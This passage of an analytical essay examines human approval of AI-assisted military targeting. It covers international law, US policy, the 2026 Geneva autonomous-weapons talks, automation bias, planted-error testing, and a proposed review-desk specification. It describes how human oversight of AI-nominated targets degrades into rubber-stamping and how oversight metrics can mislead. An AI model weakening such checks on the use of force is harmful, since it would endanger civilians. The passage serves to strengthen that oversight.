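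Article 51(5)(a) comes closest to a rule about separate targets. It forbids a bombardment that treats several clearly separated military objectives in a town, or another area with a similar concentration of civilians, as one objective. A commander may not, for example, shell a whole district to destroy three enemy trucks parked in different streets. But the rule covers how the attack is carried out, not how it is approved, so a commander may sign one list naming all three trucks if crews then aim at each one.

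The proportionality rule is a greater obstacle to careless batch approval. In the earlier example, 30 of the list's 39 expected civilian deaths were at a command post in a block of flats. If the strike on the flats is a separate attack, the commander must weigh those 30 deaths against the value of that command post, and cannot offset them with the remote depots on the same list. Several states say they measure military advantage across an attack as a whole, which leaves room to argue about what counts as one attack. Even so, a commander can lawfully approve ten targets with one signature only if someone has properly judged the harm from attacking them.

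The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified Additional Protocol I. Türkiye has not joined it either, as it reminded other states on the last day of the expert talks in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Many of the treaty's rules bind states outside it as customary law, and the United States accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions and avoid excessive harm to civilians.

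### American policy on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have said "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. They have also said that human judgement does not require manual control of the weapon, since a person can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

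The directive requires approval from several people, but long before anyone fires. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and senior officials must approve them again before they enter service. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review for urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks.

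Another provision resembles an approval that expires. An autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. The commander sets the time limit, which restricts how long the weapon may act but does not guarantee a person time to think.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon has revised the directive since the White House memorandum that Just Security reported in July 2026.

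However, the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a report by Bloomberg News. A new chapter on the future envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", in place of systems in which a human initiates them. A person would then have to object to stop an attack, instead of approving one to start it. The chapter also raises the possibility that fast-moving wars will require completely autonomous systems. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on relying on AI but does not provide them.

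A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This does not contradict the new chapter, because the official was describing current systems and the chapter concerns future ones. But a commander can be in charge of a decision without approving each attack separately.

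### Human control of nuclear decisions

American policy is more specific about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Department of Defense promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using them. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress said that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out such a decision. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

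These commitments are meant to keep a machine from making the decision, but they do not require a second person to agree with the president.

### Should a person decide on every attack?

The roboticist Noel Sharkey distinguished five levels of human control over targeting, and later writers have used them to discuss when the law should require a human decision.

| Level | Who does what | Separate human decision for each attack? |
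|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person considers the target before starting any attack | Yes |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Yes, if the person chooses them one at a time |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Yes |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Only if the person objects |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no human involvement | No |

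In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that no single level of human control suits every weapon. They would make the stricter levels the default, because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave in combat. States could allow less control only for exceptions listed in an international agreement, and weapons that shoot down incoming missiles are an obvious candidate.

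According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the human must help prevent unlawful attacks when the machine goes wrong, be someone a court can hold responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. A targeting officer who clicks "accept" all day without reading may fail to help prevent unlawful attacks but still be someone a court can hold responsible. The research on habituation and automation bias therefore weakens the case for approval as a safeguard against error more than the case for it as a source of accountability.

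Opponents reply that people exercise most of their control before the final button press. At the Geneva talks, Israel listed system design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon as ways to exercise human judgement without continuous supervision. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that debate, also records Britain's argument that focusing on one person at one moment would miss other important controls. For example, a commander who sends a munition only into an empty valley protects civilians more reliably than an operator who must recognise them in a blurred picture.

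The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of armed conflict, accepts part of this reply. It told the same meeting that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon, but does require people to control its effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack". A general decision to trust a system would not meet that standard, because the user must be able to anticipate and limit what it will do in a particular attack.

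Errors can also occur during planning, as happened in Minab. Control by design and planning depends on people checking their assumptions at that stage, just as approval depends on the operator checking them at the end.

### What states agreed in September 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Existing law applies to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, so the dispute is over new rules specifically for them.

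Early drafts contained limits that come close to deliberate friction. CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) advised states to restrict the types of target, duration, area and "the number of engagements" a weapon could undertake autonomously. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a later draft also called for a way to deactivate the weapon and assurances that only a human could change its targets and mission limits.

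Unlike separate approvals, a cap on engagements limits mistakes even if the operator has stopped paying attention, although it does not prevent the first few. Suppose the software in a loitering weapon mistakes a local type of farm truck for a rocket launcher. With a cap of five, the weapon can hit five farm trucks before a person has to authorise more. With separate approvals, an operator might refuse the first. But if the operator has a 17 per cent chance of catching each error, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, they will approve strikes on almost five trucks on average before the first refusal (0.83 / 0.17). At 5 per cent, the average is 19.

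During the final week, the chair proposed a revision that dropped the phrase "number of engagements". Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked to restore it, and the ICRC supported them because it thought the phrase gave concrete guidance about scale. Public accounts of the final report do not show whether the phrase was restored.

The ICRC also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. The bus could stop being a lawful target before a weapon sent to attack it arrives, whereas a tank usually remains one. An earlier draft included this restriction, and the ICRC asked states to restore it and to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

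Delegates also disagreed about whether people must be able to put their judgement into effect throughout a weapon's operation, as one proposed phrase required. Singapore objected that air defences may face threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for a human to intervene meaningfully. This is a strong objection for missile defence but a weak one for a drone that hunts trucks for an hour, so a single rule would be too strict for missile defence or too loose for the drone.

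Israel preferred "control and human judgment" to the older phrase "human judgment and control", which it thought could suggest continuous control over a weapon. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both nouns. The chair used Israel's preferred order when presenting the final report, and Türkiye stated for the record that it did not read the phrase as requiring constant direct control.

States adopted the non-binding report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States sought flexibility in the parts on human judgement. The text affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), but late changes removed references to ethical considerations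 and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. A less predictable weapon is harder to plan for, so these cuts weaken the argument that planning can replace approval.

The final report helps distinguish approving a group of targets from leaving the choice of targets to the weapon. The chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If people approve only a class and the system decides which objects belong to it, the system can still count as autonomous. For example, a commander who approves a column of six trucks that scouts are watching has chosen a group, while one who approves "any armed truck in the valley" has left the choice to the weapon.

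Automation bias received less attention. In March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called it a threat to meaningful human control, but said that a paragraph on bias in the draft was instead about algorithmic bias, meaning prejudice built into the software. The chair's and Human Rights Watch's summaries of the adopted text mention neither automation bias nor a minimum time for judgement.

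### The Review Conference of November 2026

At their Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November, the treaty's members gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", as the conference president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

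Nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The group works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia accepted that human control is important but insisted that each state should choose what form it takes, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. If that view prevails, a future agreement could require human control but let each armed force decide whether that means a person approving every attack, a cap on engagements or a commander's decision to launch.

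## Which designs keep a confirmation step from becoming a habit?

Commanders and designers are largely free to choose the confirmation steps that people are most likely to keep taking seriously. Varying how a prompt looks and making people judge before they see the software's answer, both discussed earlier, are partial remedies. Other designs change the question, how often it appears, who answers it and how long the answer stays valid. Almost all the evidence for these other designs comes from outside the armed forces.

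### Ask a specific question

The ward simulation that ISMP cites tested ten chemotherapy nurses in a laboratory fitted out like their unit. An actor playing a colleague programmed the infusion pumps, sometimes wrongly, and each nurse checked 14 of them as the second checker while actors playing patients interrupted. For half of the pumps, the nurses used their unit's existing checklist, which had an instruction at the top to check the patient's identity. Nurses on the real unit did not routinely do this.

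For the other half they used a revised list with a separate item for comparing the name and record number on the patient's armband with those on the drug label. This item produced the 65-percentage-point gain in spotting wrong patients that ISMP reports, though the researchers tested each list on only 20 such errors. The revised list took no longer, even though nurses had to go to the bedside.

The researchers had also added a general reminder to stop and ask whether the order made sense. Nurses could recognise some of the planted errors only from their knowledge of chemotherapy, and they caught none of these with either list.

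The armband item probably worked because it specified where to look and what to compare, which the reminder left to the nurse. People who oversee AI agents seem to have a similar difficulty. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people supervised a program that writes software. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

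In targeting, the prompt "Are you sure?" is equivalent to the general reminder. A better prompt would show the image used to label a building beside the newest one and ask the officer to mark every difference. At Minab, this could have drawn attention to the new wall and the football pitch, if someone had obtained a recent image.

A specific question catches only the error it names, so designers have to know which errors to expect. Lists also tend to grow because people add items after each accident, and a long list makes people more likely to tick items without looking. Designers can keep a list short by leaving out anything software can check, such as the age of an image. The simulation was small and brief, and nobody knows whether the armband item would still work after a thousand uses.

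### Plant errors among the real cases

People miss things more often when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. A pause prevents only some of these misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reviews experiments in which people searched pictures for a rare object. In simple searches, people sometimes pressed "nothing there" from habit, and a forced delay or a chance to correct the answer removed these slips. Neither reduced mistakes in difficult searches.

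Planting known cases among the real ones makes the thing people are checking for less rare. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener examining the image learns at once whether they caught it, and managers get a hit rate for each screener. Under European Union rules, screeners who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

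The effect on detection is promising. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports that had adopted the system detected more threats than those that had not. In one of the paper's own experiments, in which students looked for rare letters among similar ones, planted cases raised detection of the real cases from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent, with no significant rise in false alarms.

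The benefit depended on what the team planted. When students searched for both T and O but every planted case contained the same letter, they got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, which may explain the result. A targeting desk that planted only schools might therefore do little to improve detection of clinics, or of houses whose occupants had changed.

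Chen and Howe themselves got less encouraging results when they compared planted cases with double reading in a laboratory version of breast screening. They planted so many cases that 44 per cent of all images contained a target. Volunteers found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and it was unclear whether they had become better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe could not recommend a clinical trial.

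Suppose that planting raises the share of wrong nominations a desk catches by eight points, but makes reviewers refuse one more valid target in a hundred. If 20 of 1,000 nominations were wrong, the desk would stop 1.6 more wrong ones and refuse 9.8 more valid ones. Planting would then be worthwhile only if a wrong attack were more than about six times as bad as missing a valid target.

Feedback also matters. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people lean towards answering "nothing there", without a clear change in how well they can tell whether a target is present. Feedback after every case strengthened this tendency, perhaps because most of it confirmed that nothing was there. Smaller studies reported larger effects, so the average effect may be too high. Even so, a desk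 should probably give immediate feedback only on planted errors, and avoid constant messages confirming that routine approvals were right.

### What planting would take in targeting

To test reviewers the way airports test screeners with planted threats, a targeting desk would have to plant civilian buildings that its records wrongly describe as military. Someone would need to build these cases from real images and realistic false records, and keep changing them so that reviewers do not learn to recognise them.

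Realistic test images are hard to produce, even at airports. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected threat images from a European airport. The screeners judged about a third of the images unrealistic. Some showed a bomb that seemed to pass through another object, and others showed a gun where no terrorist would put it.

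A mistake with a planted target would also be far more dangerous than one in airport screening. A screener who misses a projected gun lets a passenger board with a harmless bag, but if a reviewer approves a school planted as a test target, only the system's safeguards prevent a crew from receiving its coordinates. The planted record should therefore carry no usable coordinates, and a separate program should block it from being passed on. Planted records should also be stored separately from the target database so that nobody later mistakes one for intelligence.

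### Add friction only where the risk is high

If a confirmation step appears rarely and usually for a good reason, people have less chance to get used to it and more reason to read it. Suppose 20 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and a rule selects 100 for close review, including 12 of the wrong ones. Reviewers then find an error in about one in eight of the selected cases, compared with one in fifty if they examined all 1,000.

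People may not focus their checks on the riskiest cases unprompted. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants oversaw software that graded students' tests. Most began by regrading every test themselves. They later proposed concentrating on cases where the software was likely to fail or an error would matter most, such as unusual answers and students it had wrongly failed. The workshops did not test whether this would catch more errors.

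The weakness is that the rule can miss risky cases, and the other 900 nominations in the example still contain eight wrong ones. Software confidence is a poor rule by itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the other's, presumably because one signalled its own errors more reliably.

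It is better to trigger close review with facts that the software did not infer, such as an old image, a disagreement between two databases, or a nearby school. The desk should also send a random sample of the nominations the rule did not select for close review, since otherwise nobody will learn what the rule misses.

### Give the second reviewer different evidence

Findings on pairs who search the same picture are mixed. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which both searchers tended to miss the same things, while Becker and colleagues mention another in which pairs reduced the low-prevalence effect.

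A second review is more useful if the reviewer works from a separate source, such as a radar image, a civilian map or a report from someone who knows the town. The reviewer should write down what the building is before seeing its label. This takes staff time, and the desk may have to wait for a source that may not exist. The desk also has to trace where each source came from, because two reports that copied the same old database entry count as only one source.

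### Limit how fast one person can approve

Laboratories that examine smear tests for cervical cancer already limit how many slides one person may review. *Informatics applied to cytology* gives the American limits as 100 slides in eight hours and 12.5 an hour, or 4.8 minutes per slide. Staff must record the number of slides they examine and the hours they spend.

Speed seems to matter in slide screening. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts* cites research in which screening time fell from 5 minutes a slide to 3.7. The share of slides in which staff found something abnormal fell from 10.4 to 8.3 per cent, and false negatives rose from 3.8 to 7.0 per cent. Yet the article also reports that American regulators doubled the daily limit to 200 slides for staff who use an automated imaging system. Commanders could come under the same pressure to raise a cap once software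 seems to be doing part of the work.

Airports limit how long screeners work at a stretch rather than how many images they review. Under European rules quoted in CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), screeners should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least ten minutes away from them. The evidence for such breaks depends on the task. People who watch radar for brief signals get worse over time, but *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that mammogram readers mostly improved as they worked through a batch. One likely reason is that a mammogram stays on the screen for as long as the reader wants. A targeting officer reviewing still images works under similar conditions, while a sensor operator watching live video is closer to the radar watcher.

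If each officer could review at most 12.5 nominations an hour, 5,000 nominations a day would take 400 hours of review, or 50 people on eight-hour shifts. With fewer people, some nominations would have to wait. A cap also wouldn't ensure that officers use the time to review, since an officer could approve twelve targets in a minute and do nothing for the rest of the hour.

### Let approvals lapse, and make stopping easy

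Approvals that expire create more prompts, and if renewing takes one click, officers will soon renew without looking. Renewal should therefore require new information, such as a later image. Nobody appears to have tested whether expiry improves decisions.

Approving a target should take several distinct actions, while withdrawing approval should take one press, with no reason required and no second prompt. Close air support already makes stopping easier than approving, since only the controller can clear an attack but anyone involved can abort it. Puscas describes the interface as a way to intervene when events on the ground no longer match the assumptions made in planning. Intervention works only if the stop command reaches the weapon, so staff at the desk have to practise stopping and time how long the command takes to arrive.

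An attack that is easy to stop is also easier to stop by mistake. An accidental press can lose a target, and an officer who misreads the situation can halt a valid attack. If the target is a building, this usually means a delay, but if it is a missile that will hit a ship in 40 seconds, the ship could be lost. This design therefore suits some weapons much better than others.

### How to tell whether a step still works

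A commander can measure how often reviewers refuse a target, how long they take, and how many planted errors they catch, but all three measures can be misleading.

A low rejection rate may mean that the nominations are good or that reviewers are not checking them. Suppose two desks each receive 1,000 nominations. At one, ten are wrong, and the reviewers refuse exactly those ten. At the other, 100 are wrong, and inattentive reviewers refuse five of them along with five valid targets. Both desks reject 1 per cent, but the second has approved 95 wrong targets. A quota for refusals would make this worse, because reviewers could meet it by refusing valid targets at random.

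Reviewers may also notice a problem and let it pass. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI-generated scores for teaching videos, including some scores that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts reported less agreement with the wrong scores, but revised their own ratings only slightly more often for them (21 per cent of the time) than for correct ones (17 per cent). A desk that records only "approve" and "refuse" would not capture such doubts, so reviewers need a way to record a doubt without blocking the target.

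Decision times are easy to collect, but a short one does not prove that nobody looked. *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* gives three to five seconds as the average inspection time for an X-ray image at an airport checkpoint. Faster decisions are not always less accurate, either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who used a new display to check an AI agent's work found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

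An average decision time can hide rushed approvals. If an officer approves 90 targets in two seconds each and spends ten minutes on each of ten others, the average is a reasonable-looking 62 seconds. The spread of times would show the 90 quick approvals. Comparing times with the difficulty of each case also helps, because someone who reads the evidence should usually take longer when it conflicts.

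The catch rate on planted errors is the best of the three measures because the desk knows the right answer. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct scores. They caught 29 per cent of the smallest errors and 55 per cent of the largest, so a desk could raise its catch rate by planting more obvious mistakes.

Riz à Porta and colleagues found an average hit rate of 88 per cent on this measure at the airport they studied, but warned that it probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95 per cent for baggage screeners. The two figures come from different places and methods, but the gap between them is a good reason for outsiders to run occasional tests of their own.

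Catch rates based on only a few planted errors are also imprecise. An officer who catches 16 of 20 has an observed catch rate of 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly lie between 58 and 92 per cent.

### A specification for one targeting desk

Suppose a desk reviews buildings that software has nominated for attacks at least a day away. It receives 400 nominations a day, and one in fifty is wrong. The numbers below are starting points for a trial, and the desk should adjust them as results come in.

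| Element | Setting |
|---|---|
| Sorting | Close review for any nomination with an image more than 30 days old, records that disagree, or a school, clinic or home nearby; also for 20 others a day, chosen at random |
| First judgement | The reviewer sees the newest image without the label and records "military", "civilian" or "unsure" |
| Specific question | The reviewer marks every difference between the newest image and the one behind the label |
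| Second reviewer | In close review only, working alone from a separate source; the target waits if no such source exists |
| Cap | Twelve ordinary reviews or four close reviews per person per hour |
| Planted errors | 25 a day, of several kinds, with feedback straight after each answer |
| Approval | One decision per building, which lapses after 48 hours or when new information about the site arrives |
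| Stopping | One press by anyone at the desk, the legal adviser or the crew; restoring the target takes a new review |

If sorting selects 100 nominations, close review covers 120 real ones and perhaps five planted ones. With two reviewers each spending 15 minutes on a case, that takes 62.5 hours a day. The other 280 real nominations and 20 planted ones take 25 hours at five minutes each. Fifteen people could do all of this if each reviewed for six hours a shift, and covering a seven-day week would take a staff of about 21. Close review of all 400 real nominations would take about 34 people a day, even without the planted cases.

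With the planted errors, reviewers would meet a wrong nomination about once in 13 cases instead of once in 50. Each reviewer would see about 43 planted errors a month, enough to estimate an 80 per cent catch rate to within about 12 points either way. If the desk caught 70 per cent of the eight real errors a day, each error caught would take a little under 16 hours of staff time. The 70 per cent figure is an assumption, which the planted errors would test.

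The specification would be far too slow for striking a launcher about to fire or defending troops under attack, which need the quicker procedures described earlier. Even for buildings, a surge in nominations would tempt commanders to shorten the reviews, so under this design any nominations above the hourly cap wait. A commander who wants a target reviewed sooner can order a shorter review, but only by name, in writing and for that target. If reviewers catch fewer than 70 per cent of planted errors over a month, the desk cuts the cap from twelve ordinary reviews an hour to eight until the rate recovers.
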